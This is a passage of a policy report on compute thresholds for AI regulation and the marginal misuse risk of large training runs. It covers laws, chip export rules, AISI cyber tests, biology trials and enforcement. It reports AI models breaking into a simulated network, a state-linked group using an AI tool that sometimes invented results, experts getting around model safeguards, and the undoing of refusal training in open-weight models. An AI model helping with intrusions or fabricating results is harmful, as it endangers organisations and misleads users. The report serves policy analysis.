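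Newer chips usually do more computing per watt, so a fixed limit in megawatts allows more computing every year. If efficiency improved by 40% a year, a 20-megawatt site would have about twice the computing capacity after two years and still be within the limit.

### The thresholds in the law

As of December 2026, the European Union and California have compute thresholds in force for AI developers, while New York and Illinois have passed laws that mostly take effect later.

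| Law | Threshold | Status | Main duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ FLOP | In force | Notify the Commission, test the model, reduce serious risks, report incidents, secure the model |
| California SB 53 | 10²⁶ FLOP; more duties above $500 million in revenue | In force since January 2026 | Publish reports on new models, report incidents; large developers also publish a safety framework |
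| New York RAISE Act | 10²⁶ FLOP and $500 million in revenue | Applies from January 2027 | Close to California's |
| Illinois SB 315 | 10²⁶ FLOP; more duties above $500 million in revenue | Partly from January 2027, mostly from January 2028 | Similar, plus a yearly independent audit |

The EU presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP poses "systemic risk" unless its developer can show otherwise. The Commission can also put a model below that threshold in this class if it is capable enough. Its guidelines treat 10²³ FLOP as a sign that a model is general-purpose, which gives its developer lighter duties such as keeping technical documentation.

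California's threshold includes the compute a developer later uses to fine-tune a model or improve it by trial and error, according to AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025). A small company above 10²⁶ operations must still describe its model publicly and report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger. Most of the law's other duties apply only to developers that also exceed the revenue threshold, as Carnegie Endowment (2025) notes. These developers must explain how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, and regularly send the state summaries of the risks from models they use internally.

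New York's governor signed an amended version of the state's frontier AI law in March 2026 that closely follows California's, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). Illinois followed in July. Its ban on false statements about catastrophic risk starts in January 2027, and its audit and incident-reporting requirements start a year later, according to National Law Review's *Illinois Raises the Bar for Frontier AI Governance*.

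There is no federal threshold. President Biden's 2023 order, since revoked, required developers to report training runs above 10²⁶ operations, or above 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequences. A newer order from the Trump administration sets up a voluntary scheme and lets the director of the National Security Agency choose the models, as Mondaq's *Illinois Imposes Transparency And Safety Obligations On Frontier AI Systems* explains.

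The tenfold gap between the European and American thresholds can affect which laws cover a model. Epoch AI estimates, with low confidence, that OpenAI used 6.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train GPT-5, which would put it above the EU's threshold and below California's. None of these laws comes close to regulating consumer products, and none forbids a training run merely for exceeding its threshold. They therefore don't support the fear that any compute threshold must lead to a licence for gaming cards.

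### The gaming card that crossed the line

A US rule on chips reached a gaming card in October 2023. The United States had begun restricting AI chips a year earlier, using a test that combined a chip's processing performance with how fast it could exchange data with other chips. Nvidia responded by selling China the A800 and H800, versions of its best data-centre chips with slower links. The 2023 rule dropped the test for links and set a limit of 4,800 on total processing performance (TPP). It also set limits based on performance per square millimetre, so that makers could not avoid the rule by dividing a powerful chip into smaller ones.

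Officials tried to spare consumers by applying looser rules to chips that weren't designed or marketed for data centres. Exporters needed a licence to send a data-centre chip to China if it reached 4,800 TPP, and they could expect a refusal. The rule also covered some slower data-centre chips. Consumer chips below 4,800 TPP were exempt. For those at or above that level, the exporter had to notify the government, which could then ask for a licence application. Officials said they wanted to see where a small number of high-end gaming chips were going.

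The RTX 4090 was one of them. It sold for about $1,600 in the United States, and its TPP was about 5,285, about 10% over the limit. Nvidia's L40S, a data-centre card based on the same processor design, faced the stricter treatment. The two cards differed in more than marketing, since the L40S had a larger memory, for example, but "designed or marketed for" describes what a seller intends. It doesn't stop a buyer from putting a gaming card in a server, and the press soon reported that Chinese workshops were rebuilding 4090s for that purpose.

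In December 2023 Nvidia released the RTX 4090 D for China, with fewer processing cores and a TPP of about 4,700. Nvidia said it was about 5% slower in games. An AI company lost about 11% of each card's performance and could make up for this by buying nine cards instead of eight. With the RTX 5090 D in 2025, Nvidia cut the card's advertised AI performance by 29% and left its gaming hardware largely unchanged. The limit affected gamers very little, but it can't have been much of an obstacle to anyone building a cluster. A limit on the number of cards per buyer would have separated gamers from cluster builders better, though it would have required sellers to track their customers.

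A limit on arithmetic speed can also seriously underrate a chip meant for inference. Nvidia's H20, its replacement data-centre chip for China, had only about 15% of the H100's TPP but could read its memory faster, and memory speed often matters more than arithmetic speed when a model is generating text. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* describes an index that accounts for memory and communication between chips. By this measure, the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6 times in a year, while capacity in 8-bit operations grew only 2.6 times.

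### Why the line has to move

Leading developers use more compute every year, so a fixed threshold covers more and more models. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, the compute used in the largest training runs doubles about every six months. Only a few models exceed 10²⁶ FLOP today, but Mondaq reports forecasts of about 30 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. A regulator who wants to watch only the newest and most capable models therefore has to keep raising the threshold, and there is already a proposal to raise the EU's to 10²⁶.

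Better algorithms have the opposite effect. Ho and colleagues estimated in 2024 that the compute language models need to reach a given level of performance had been halving about every eight months, with a plausible range of 5 to 14 months. At that rate, a capability that takes 10²⁶ FLOP today would take 10²⁵ in a little over two years. Gundlach and colleagues found in 2025 that much of this progress appears only in large models, so small ones have improved less than the average suggests. A regulator who wants to keep a particular capability under control still has to lower the threshold over time.

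A government therefore can't say whether its threshold is out of date until it has decided what the threshold is for. The EU lets the Commission change its threshold without a new law, as Al Ramiah and colleagues (2025) point out in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, but no formula updates it automatically. California's Department of Technology must recommend by January 2027, and annually after that, whether to change the state's definitions. The law requires the department to keep them aimed at "the frontier of artificial intelligence development", which suggests that the state's threshold will rise.

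A compute limit that is repeatedly lowered to keep covering the same capability will eventually reach consumer hardware. Koopmanschap and Barten compare four proposed treaties that would ban training runs above a limit, which ranges from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ FLOP. The strictest would also require monitoring of runs above 10²² FLOP and groups of more than 16 H100s. Eight RTX 5090s could in principle complete a run of 10²² FLOP in about six months, so a rich hobbyist could reach the monitoring threshold at home. Sastry and colleagues advise governments to exclude small-scale compute from any controls. If the compute needed for a dangerous capability keeps falling, a government will eventually have to choose between following that advice and continuing to control the capability through compute.

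### Running a model that someone else trained

Consumers can benefit from a large training run by downloading the model it produced. Epoch AI found that a single RTX 5090, which cost less than $2,500, could run open-weight models that matched the best models of 6 to 12 months earlier. In July 2025, for example, a Qwen model from Alibaba that fits on such a card scored 53 on a general capability index. OpenAI's o1, released in December 2024, had scored 52.

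This measurement dates from August 2025, and it may overstate the ability of small models, whose developers are more likely to tune them for particular tests. Another way to measure the lag is to count the months until an open-weight model of any size matches a score that a closed model reached first. *How far behind are open models?* gives the example of DeepSeek R1, which matched a score of OpenAI's o1-preview 4.3 months later. This method can make closed models look further ahead if testers run more of them. According to more recent figures in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, open-weight models trailed the best closed models by about four months overall in the first part of 2026, and by 6 to 7 months in hacking ability in October. However, many of the leading open-weight models are far too big for a gaming card, so these figures are a better guide to what a company with a few servers can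 run than to what a gamer can.

A threshold on training can still matter here, because somebody had to train the model before anyone could download it. But it has to apply to the right models, and the best open-weight ones often fall below it. Epoch AI's data make this quite clear:

| Model | Release | Estimated training FLOP | Capability score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | 126 |
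| Grok 4 | July 2025 | 5 × 10²⁶ | 147 |
| Kimi K2.5 (open weights) | January 2026 | 5.8 × 10²⁴ | 148 |

The EU's compute threshold covers GPT-4, which is now badly outdated, but not Kimi K2.5, which is much more capable. Grok 4 took about 86 times as much compute as Kimi K2.5 for nearly the same score. The estimate for Grok 4 is speculative, and developers of smaller models can save compute by training on the outputs of larger ones, which the totals leave out. But even if the ratio were off by several times, Grok 4 would still have taken far more compute.

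Inference further weakens training thresholds, because a model can often solve a harder problem if it reasons for longer or makes many attempts. In *Beyond Training*, Ansari (2026) gives the example of a capability that would normally take 10²⁶ FLOP of training but might take only 10²⁴ if the developer makes up the difference with inference. Pistillo and Villalobos, as cited by Ansari, identified three other ways to stay below a threshold: fine-tuning a smaller model, reusing parts of existing models, and expanding an already trained model. California's rule on counting later training closes some of these gaps but doesn't address inference.

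A separate threshold for inference would be hard to set. Writing a token (a word or part of one) takes about two operations for each parameter the model uses. If a model uses 100 billion parameters at a time, a 1,000-token answer takes about 2 × 10¹⁴ operations. Ten thousand attempts at the same problem take 2 × 10¹⁸, which is about an hour and a half for one H100 and a fifty-millionth of California's training threshold. A limit low enough to catch this would also catch many ordinary users. The price per token of inference at a given level of performance also fell more than tenfold between April 2023 and March 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025*.

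### Whether thresholds are worth having

Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler made the main case for thresholds in *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024). More training compute generally produces a more capable model. The amount is easy to calculate, developers can estimate it before training begins, and outsiders can check it at least roughly. Heim and Koessler would use compute as a first filter to pick out the few models worth examining, and then use closer tests to determine which precautions are necessary. They don't think compute measures risk well enough to be the only basis for a developer's obligations. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) adds that a compute filter burdens very few companies, and those only once or twice a year.

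In the 2024 paper *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, Sara Hooker, then head of the AI company Cohere's research lab, argued that compute thresholds in their current form were shortsighted and likely to fail. She wrote that the relationship between compute and risk is uncertain and changes quickly, and that small new models often outperform much larger old ones. If governments use thresholds anyway, she recommended that they adjust the figures over time and combine compute with other measures of risk.

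Events since then have supported Hooker on the facts, as the comparison between GPT-4 and Kimi K2.5 shows. But Heim and Koessler's filter can be useful even if it misses models like Kimi K2.5. New capabilities have mostly appeared first in models from developers with a lot of compute, and cheaper models have matched them some months later. A threshold can therefore give a government early notice of new capabilities, though it can't stop them from spreading afterwards.

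Later contributors mostly take positions between the two. Ansari describes Pistillo and colleagues as fairly sympathetic to thresholds, provided that regulators also test what models can do and monitor them after release. Erben and colleagues worked out how developers should count their compute under the EU's rules, and say that enforcement for inference is still an open problem. Watson would replace the single number with a weighted set of measures. Ansari concludes that training thresholds are useful for screening but can't be a whole regulatory system.

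Some critics would regulate capabilities directly. When Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047, he objected that it set strict standards based on a model's size without properly considering whether the model was used in a high-risk setting. OpenAI now wants national safety requirements to be "capability-based", according to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026). This is sensible because capabilities are closer to what people are worried about. But finding out what a model can do requires testing it, and the most informative tests are possible only after training has begun. California's law directs the officials who review its definitions to favour ones that are simple, that outsiders can verify and that developers can apply before they start training. Compute does well on all three. The two approaches can also be combined, with a compute threshold determining who has to run the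 tests and the results determining what happens next.

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) points out that most risks vary continuously, while a threshold creates a sharp boundary. A model just below 10²⁶ FLOP is no safer than one just above it. How much this matters depends on what the law requires above the threshold. If a harmless model exceeds a reporting threshold, its developer loses some staff time, but if it exceeds the threshold for a ban, nobody can use it. A government that wants to prohibit large training runs therefore needs much better evidence than one that only requires reporting that its threshold separates dangerous models from harmless ones.

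## Estimating how much large compute adds to misuse

Before a government forbids large training runs to prevent misuse, it needs to know how much harm they add beyond what people could do without them. Researchers call this marginal risk, meaning the harm that occurs with a technology minus the harm that would have occurred without it. For example, a chatbot adds almost no marginal risk when it repeats frightening information from a library book.

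The marginal risk depends on whether the baseline is no AI or the models that anyone can already download. Suppose, with invented numbers, that criminals would commit 100 successful frauds a year without AI, 150 with downloadable models, and 160 with the best models that companies offer online. AI then adds 60 frauds a year, but a rule that removed only the best models would prevent 10 of them. If M in the earlier inequality is the harm from all 60, e for this rule is one sixth. Evidence that criminals use AI helps to estimate the 60, but justifying a restriction on large compute requires evidence about the 10.

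The comparison also changes over time. If downloadable models catch up with the best ones, there will be 160 frauds whether or not a government removes the best ones. The marginal risk of the best models will have fallen to zero, even though people are worse off. A low marginal risk can mean either that a model does little harm or that others like it have already spread.

### Four routes to a misuser

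Someone who wants to misuse AI can train a new model, run many copies of an existing one, adapt an open-weight model, or pay for a hosted service.

| Route | Rough amount of compute | Who usually owns the machines |
|---|---|---|
| Training a new model | 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ FLOP for a strong general model; sometimes only a laptop for a specialised one | Large AI and cloud companies; anyone, for the smallest models |
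| Running many copies | Perhaps one H100 for each copy of a leading model | Cloud companies, or whoever has the model's files |
| Adapting an open-weight model | Often less than a millionth of a large training run | The misuser, or a company that rents out servers |
| Using a hosted service | None of the user's own, beyond an ordinary computer | The AI developer or its cloud provider |

Training a strong general model is too expensive for nearly all criminals. Kimi K2.5, which was unusually cheap, took an estimated 5.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP. At the speeds assumed earlier, that would take 1,000 H100s five and a half months. Renting them at $2 per chip-hour would cost about $8 million, not counting staff, data and failed experiments. A government or a few criminal groups could afford this.

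A single copy of a model needs far less. One attack in the British test described below used 73.1 million tokens over about 15 hours. OpenAI doesn't publish the size of its models, but if the one tested uses 100 billion parameters for each token, the attack took about 1.5 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, or roughly two-thirds of one H100 for those 15 hours. A thousand simultaneous attacks would need about 660 H100s. A million would need 660,000, which is most of the capacity of Meta's Prometheus site. These figures could be wrong by a factor of ten in either direction. Even so, running a million AI hackers rather than a thousand, which is Patel's worry, would clearly take large data centres, while running one would not.

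Adapting a model means training it a little more on new material. For a model that uses 100 billion parameters at a time, training on 100 million tokens of new text takes about 6 × 10¹⁹ FLOP. Memory is a bigger obstacle with the largest models. Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, has 2.8 trillion parameters (Maier 2026, *Kimi K3.1 Pro*). Even stored at half a byte each, these parameters would fill the memory of 18 H100s. Three servers with eight H100s each could hold them and would rent for about $48 an hour.

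### Hacking with a hosted model

The best evidence on hosted models comes from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI. AISI spent five months building Zero Energy, a simulation of the network of a company that does confidential research. Unlike AISI's earlier simulations, it had no planted way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that these two OpenAI models broke in on every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* gives the counts as 12 out of 12 runs for GPT-6.2 Astra and 11 out of 11 for GPT-6 Astra. AISI had predicted that no model released in 2026 would succeed, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*.

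GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). GPT-6 Astra needed 42.6 hours and $429. The fastest run of all took a little over five hours and cost about $50.

Some conditions made the test easier than a real attack. The models ran without the safeguards of the public versions. The simulated machines had automatic protection, but no people or AI systems were watching for intruders and responding to them. A setup error also gave the models more initial access than AISI intended, though they still had no login details. Other conditions may have made the test harder. The network had no real users to deceive and no neglected old machines. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*, the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the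 British government's adviser on computer security, thinks the network may have been more secure than many real company networks.

GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all twelve attempts, so it would probably succeed on this network at least three-quarters of the time. But all twelve attempts were on the same network, so they are much weaker evidence about other networks. The NCSC's Peter Haigh said the result doesn't prove that AI can reliably break into any well-protected organisation. He also said it was possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could break into some British company networks unaided.

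*Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, an evaluation by the security company Irregular, reached a similar conclusion. GPT-6 Astra could consistently find and exploit serious flaws in a range of targets, but had no success against fully hardened ones. It scored 52% at evading detection, compared with 51% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Its advantage over the older model therefore seems to be in breaking in rather than staying hidden, which is a good reason for organisations to keep people watching their networks.

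AISI didn't measure how much the models would help a human attacker. Skilled hackers could already break into company networks, so for them the marginal risk is mainly that they could do it more cheaply and more often. The NCSC takes much the same view in *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), where it expects AI to make hostile groups faster and more efficient, and to let them operate on a larger scale, without fundamentally changing what they want. For someone with no hacking skills the difference could be much greater, because $168 might buy an attack they could never have carried out themselves.

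Low prices help defenders too. When AISI had several models look for weaknesses in its own research platform, one found, for less than £150, a five-step route to other users' data. The engineers thought a routine review would probably have missed it.

### What companies and officials have reported

Developers can see some of the misuse on their own services. OpenAI has described criminals' attempts to automate malware campaigns with its models and has banned suspicious accounts, according to ITPro's *OpenAI turns to red teamers to prevent malicious ChatGPT use*. In November 2025 Google reported malware that used AI to adapt during an attack. Expert Insights' *Frontier AI Models Are An Opportunity For Security Teams* says Google has since disrupted the first campaign to use an AI-developed exploit for a flaw unknown to the software's maker.

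Anthropic reported the most detailed case in November 2025. It said that a group it believed to be sponsored by the Chinese state had used its coding tool against about 30 organisations and broken into a few of them. By Anthropic's estimate, the AI did 80 to 90% of the work, though it sometimes invented results, such as passwords that did not work. The attackers used a hosted service, so Anthropic could detect them and close their accounts.

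Such reports show that misuse happens but are poor evidence of how common it is. They leave out whatever the company failed to notice, and a developer usually can't see what people do with downloaded models. Researchers can also misjudge a case at first. In August 2025 security researchers announced they had found ransomware that used an OpenAI model, but it turned out to be a prototype from New York University. Even so, the prototype used an open-weight model small enough to run on a good laptop, so nobody could have stopped it by closing an account.

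In autumn 2026, separate AI-assisted attacks hit the Canadian government, the European Commission and a British government department, according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026). The British target was the Department for Work and Pensions, which pays state benefits. Some of its services were still offline a week later, and Prime Minister Andy Burnham called the attack "AI-enabled", according to CBS News' *British spy chief warns of AI risks, calls for global agreement*.

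This establishes that the head of a government attributes a serious attack partly to AI, but not what the AI did. "AI-enabled" could describe a persuasive email that a chatbot wrote or a model that broke in by itself. Neither news report identifies the model, says whether the attackers used a hosted service or a downloaded copy, or says whether they could have succeeded without AI. The incidents are therefore weak evidence for any particular restriction on compute, though they could become much stronger once investigators publish their findings.

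AI-assisted attacks seem to be increasing. ITPro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns* says the NCSC received more reports of them in November 2026 than in the previous six months combined. Some of the increase may come from victims and investigators looking harder for signs of AI, but probably not all of it.

### Hacking with a downloaded model

An attacker who downloads a model can use it without an account that the developer could close. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* tested two leading open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro. On 70 short hacking tasks, GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best closed models released four months earlier. On longer simulated attacks, it was nearly seven months behind. For most of 2025, AISI had measured a gap of 6 to 10 months.

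The open models were also cheaper. A simulated attack that used 100 million tokens cost about $85 with the closed models Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, compared with an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. These figures overstate DeepSeek V4-Pro's advantage, because it got less far in the attack than a weaker closed model from seven months earlier. But DeepSeek V4-Pro was also cheaper on tasks that it and Opus 4.5 both solved every time, at $0.28 per task compared with $12.50.

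Safeguards barely hindered these tests. A developer can't monitor or ban people who have their own copy of a model's files, and those people can often undo the model's training to refuse harmful requests.

The NCSC expects open-weight models to match the Astra models' hacking ability during 2027. AISI is more cautious about such predictions. Its analysis covered closed models released up to February 2026, and it warned that open developers might not repeat the larger jumps that came afterwards.

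The newest models seem to have a hacking ability that older ones lacked, since GPT-5.6 Sol failed a test that its successors passed every time. But downloadable models will probably catch up in months rather than years.

### Trials with novices in biology

In biology, the fear is that AI could help an untrained person make a dangerous virus. AI models do extremely well in written tests of the relevant knowledge. METR (2026), a research organisation that evaluates AI, notes that OpenAI's o3 beat 94% of expert virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialities. Laboratory work also takes manual skill, which written tests can't measure.

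*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of whether AI helps with this practical work. The researchers randomly assigned 153 people with very little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, to two groups. One group could use the internet. The other could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with some of the usual safety filters switched off. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked alone on harmless tasks that resemble the steps of making a virus.

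Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with 5 of the 76 without it (6.6%). With so few successes, the data are compatible with AI cutting the completion rate to about a quarter of the rate without it, or raising it to 2.6 times that rate.

Other measures slightly favoured AI. In the AI group, 68.8% of participants succeeded at keeping cells alive, compared with 55.3% in the internet group, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. The AI group also had a higher completion rate on 21 of the 22 intermediate steps tracked. Pooling all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI multiplied the success rate on a typical task by about 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. Both groups named YouTube as the most helpful resource.

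AI seems to help more with computer work than with laboratory work. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) tested novices on written questions and problems that required programming, and found that AI helped them substantially. Nearly 90% of the novices said the models' safeguards gave them little difficulty. A December 2025 announcement from DSIT, the British science ministry, was also less reassuring than the laboratory trial. *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* said that AI was helping non-experts succeed at laboratory work that had previously been out of reach.

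These findings can all be true, because a model may be excellent at explaining a procedure and still be of little use to someone who can't carry it out. The laboratory trial used models that are now well over a year old, so its results may understate what current models can do. Its participants were novices, and a trained biologist might gain more from the same advice or need it less.

Both trials are also limited as evidence for a decision about compute, because they compared people who had AI with people who didn't. They are evidence about what AI adds as a whole, but neither was designed to measure how much more a novice could do with the newest hosted model than with a good open-weight one. A government that wants to restrict large training runs because of biological misuse would need a trial with a third group that uses only open-weight models.

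### Whether risk grows with the size of the model

The most dangerous systems may not need large compute. In *The LLM Mirage*, Gupta and Reddie (2026) argue that American policy wrongly assumes that national security risks grow in proportion to the compute used to train language models. They think officials adopted this assumption partly because chips are easy to count. An adversary without large compute can build a system for one task, using specialised data, efficient algorithms and widely available hardware.

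Gupta and Reddie's strongest example comes from the war in Ukraine, where Ukrainian forces use models with millions of parameters, about a thousand times smaller than the smallest language models. These models run on small Nvidia computers with about a fourteenth of the power of an H200 data-centre chip. Gupta and Reddie also mention a dataset of Chinese origin for training a model to recognise radar and missile parts on American and allied warships. A cheap drone that can find its target may matter more in a war than a very large chatbot, and no training threshold would cover the drone's model.

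Evidence from biology also supports this. *AIxBio Horizon Scan Spring 2026* (2026), by NTI, an organisation that works on nuclear and biological threats, finds that purpose-built tools still outperform large general models on specific tasks. It cites a study in which general DNA models predicted gene activity less well than specialised ones, though further training might close the gap.

Gupta and Reddie would define the danger by what a system can do and what people intend to do with it. Independent evaluators would test hardware, data and algorithms in combination, and officials would adjust export thresholds based on the results. If a group of mid-range chips proved enough for a dangerous task, officials would lower the threshold to cover them. Gupta and Reddie object to treating the amount of compute as a measure of the danger, not to controlling hardware. They also think controls are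 easy to bargain away when the danger isn't clearly defined, because a government that hasn't said what it wants to prevent can't easily show that relaxing a rule is risky.

These are good reasons to reject the claim that a compute limit would stop AI misuse in general. But their military examples mostly concern armed forces, which have engineers and can collect their own data. A criminal who wants to break into many different companies needs a general ability to investigate and improvise. Gupta and Reddie point out that Chinese firms trained strong models on chips that export rules allowed, but those firms still used large clusters, which are far from ordinary hardware.

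AISI's tests suggest that the strongest general abilities appear first in models from developers with a lot of compute. In its records since 2023, the models best at hacking have consistently been closed. The leading closed developers have far more chips than most of their competitors, although a closed model isn't necessarily trained with the most compute. The size of a single training run is a less reliable guide to a model's ability, as the comparison between Grok 4 and Kimi K2.5 showed.

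Moonshot has more direct evidence. Maier reports that Kimi K3.1 Pro steadily became better at finding and exploiting security flaws as Moonshot increased the compute for the later stages of its training. Nobody had set out to train the model for attacks, and Moonshot traced the improvement to security material in its coding data and exercises. The improvement therefore came from the extra compute and this material together.

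General models can also make small specialised ones more dangerous. GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* argues that AI agents can increasingly operate biological design tools by themselves, so people who couldn't use these tools before may now be able to. Experts can use the agents to try many more designs. The design tool may need little compute, but the agent that makes it accessible probably came from a large training run. Gupta and Reddie are right that risk doesn't rise in proportion to training compute, but large training runs still add a good deal to the risk of some kinds of misuse.

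### Where a limit could work

Limiting each person's compute would do little to prevent hacking. If a government allowed every customer $10,000 of AI computing a month, a criminal could still pay for 59 attacks like those in the AISI test, at $168 each. A limit low enough to prevent even one attack would seriously inconvenience programmers, many of whom use more than that in a month. A per-person limit could make it harder to run a million copies of an AI model at once, but an attacker could get around it with stolen accounts, and few criminals need that many.

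A limit on who may train the most capable models works earlier, because it can delay when anyone first has one. It would have to cover every developer capable of building such a model. RUSI, a British defence think tank, expects advanced hacking ability to spread, and thinks nobody can confine it to a single model such as Claude Mythos Preview. If so, stopping one company would mostly change who first builds a model with that ability.

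Safeguards at the company that hosts a model work later, when somebody asks the model for help. OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra refuses 91.5% of requests in tests that try to trick it into helping with hacking, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also applies stricter rules to accounts it considers risky. If each attempt independently had an 8.5% chance of success, someone who tried ten times would have about a 59% chance of succeeding at least once. In practice the attempts aren't independent, and a company that notices the first few can close the account. Refusals are therefore much more useful when the host also monitors its customers.

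Determined experts can still defeat these safeguards. DSIT reported in December 2025 that AISI had found a way around the protections of every system it tested. But the time its experts needed to find a general method rose from minutes to several hours between two generations of models. Many would-be criminals would probably give up well before that.

Neither kind of measure works for long by itself. Once an open-weight model with the same abilities is released, a misuser can use it without going through the host or training a model. The measures therefore only delay misuse. For hacking, the delay is perhaps four to seven months, based on AISI's figures, and its value depends on how much software people fix in that time.

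### Changing the model instead of the hardware

A developer can also try to leave the dangerous ability out of the model. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) describes an attempt by Moonshot in October 2026. Before releasing the model for anyone to download, Moonshot removed cyberattack-related material from two stages of its training and kept the general coding tasks.

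Moonshot then compared the model with a version trained without the filtering. Both had up to three attempts at each task, which involved exploiting recently disclosed flaws in real software. The unfiltered version solved 90.5% of the tasks, and the released model solved 81.0%. Filtering doubled the failure rate from 9.5% to 19%, but the released model still solved about nine tasks for every ten that the unfiltered version solved. The previous model, Kimi K3, had scored 33%, so filtering removed only about a sixth of the improvement between generations.

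The comparison is useful because few developers publish one, but it comes from Moonshot's own test, and success on the test isn't the same as harm. If harm fell in proportion to the scores, the share prevented (e) would be about 0.1. Lawful users might lose little, since the model still does well at ordinary programming, though security staff who test their own systems may find it less helpful. A measure that prevents a tenth of the harm can be worth taking if it has almost no downsides, but it can't replace other protections.

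Filtering may also be reversible. AISI found that removing data worked well as a safeguard in open-weight protein models, but that further training could restore what had been removed. Someone with a few servers and the right material might likewise be able to retrain Kimi K3.1 Pro for hacking.

Moonshot defended the release with an argument about marginal risk. According to The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model*, the company aims not to release open weights that would extend "the absolute frontier of cyber capability". It says Kimi K3.1 Pro is behind closed models that have been public for at least three months, and that open models help organisations check old software that rarely gets a security review. But the hosts of those closed models can refuse requests and ban customers, so the better comparison is with the open-weight models people could already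 download. By that comparison, the increase from 33% to 81% is large, even with the filtering.

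## Judging whether a restriction could be enforced

A limit on large training runs can delay misuse only if somebody notices when a developer exceeds it. Violations are easy to notice if the developer needs a site the size of Colossus 2, but practically impossible to notice if a computer in a bedroom is enough. Whether a government can enforce a limit therefore depends largely on how much compute is needed to train a dangerous model.

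### Four properties of compute

Sastry and colleagues give four reasons why computing power is easier to govern than data, algorithms or finished models. Large amounts of it can be detected, suppliers can withhold it from particular people, it can be measured, and only a few companies can make AI chips. They use "AI chips" to mean high-end chips for data centres, and most of the argument does not hold for gaming cards.

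Large sites are at least as easy to detect as they were in 2024, when Sastry and colleagues wrote about clusters of thousands of chips. The biggest sites now hold the equivalent of around a million H100s, and outsiders follow their construction in satellite images. By contrast, a gaming card at full load draws about 0.6 kilowatts, less than many hair dryers.

Suppliers can refuse to sell chips or cut off a cloud customer, but these measures can be evaded. In *No Red Flags* (2026), Nanos, Patel and Sherman report that restricted Nvidia chips with a combined power draw of more than 1.5 gigawatts ended up in China. Gaming cards are much harder to restrict because shops sell them without vetting buyers and owners resell them.

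The claim about measurement is only partly right. The United Nations brief *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) says that inspectors can measure compute by operations per second, memory or the links between devices. It says they could also verify, now or in the near future, how a developer divides its compute between training and inference. Anyone can look up the speed of a chip, including one in a gaming card, but regulators still rely on developers to report the size of a training run, and nobody records what gamers run on their cards.

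Supply is still very concentrated. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the extreme ultraviolet machines that print the finest circuits, and three firms make all the high-bandwidth memory, the fast, stacked memory that AI chips need. *Measured from the feed* (2026), a paper on AI video generation, cites an estimate that the four largest AI chip designers used about 90% of this memory in 2025. They also used about 90% of the world's advanced packaging, which joins a processor to its memory, but only about 12% of advanced logic production.

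Given these shares, monitoring packaging and memory would affect few products besides AI chips, whereas rationing advanced logic would also affect phones and laptops. Gaming cards such as the RTX 5090 use ordinary graphics memory and don't need this packaging, so controls at those two steps would have little effect on gamers.

### Known chips, new chips and hidden chips

Koopmanschap and Barten start from the principle that wherever there is enough compute to break an agreement, someone must monitor it. Inspectors therefore have to keep monitored chips within the rules, make sure new chips go to monitored facilities, and find any large undeclared group of existing chips. Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight detailed proposals and found that the proposals focused most on chips already under supervision.

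Inspectors could monitor those chips with cameras, measure power and network traffic, and rerun some of the declared work to see whether the results match. If they still had doubts, they could cut the power. A lower threshold would make this more expensive because more sites would need supervision, but inspectors wouldn't lose track of chips they already knew about.

Inspectors could track new chips from the factory through packaging to the data centre. If tracking failed, governments could halt production at the few plants involved. This approach also works at almost any threshold, although a few stolen chips matter more when the threshold is low enough for them to exceed it.

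Finding hidden chips is different because smaller facilities look more like ordinary buildings, as the table shows. The training times use the speed assumed earlier, 40% of an H100's peak.

| H100-equivalents | Power | Time for 10²⁴ FLOP | Time for 10²⁶ FLOP | Visible from above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 100 megawatts | 7 hours | 29 days | Very large cooling plant |
| 10,000 | 10 megawatts | 3 days | 290 days | Cooling plant unusual for a building of this size |
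| 1,000 | 1 megawatt | 29 days | 7.9 years | Equipment also found on hospitals and hotels |
| 100 | 0.1 megawatts | 290 days | 79 years | Nothing distinctive |

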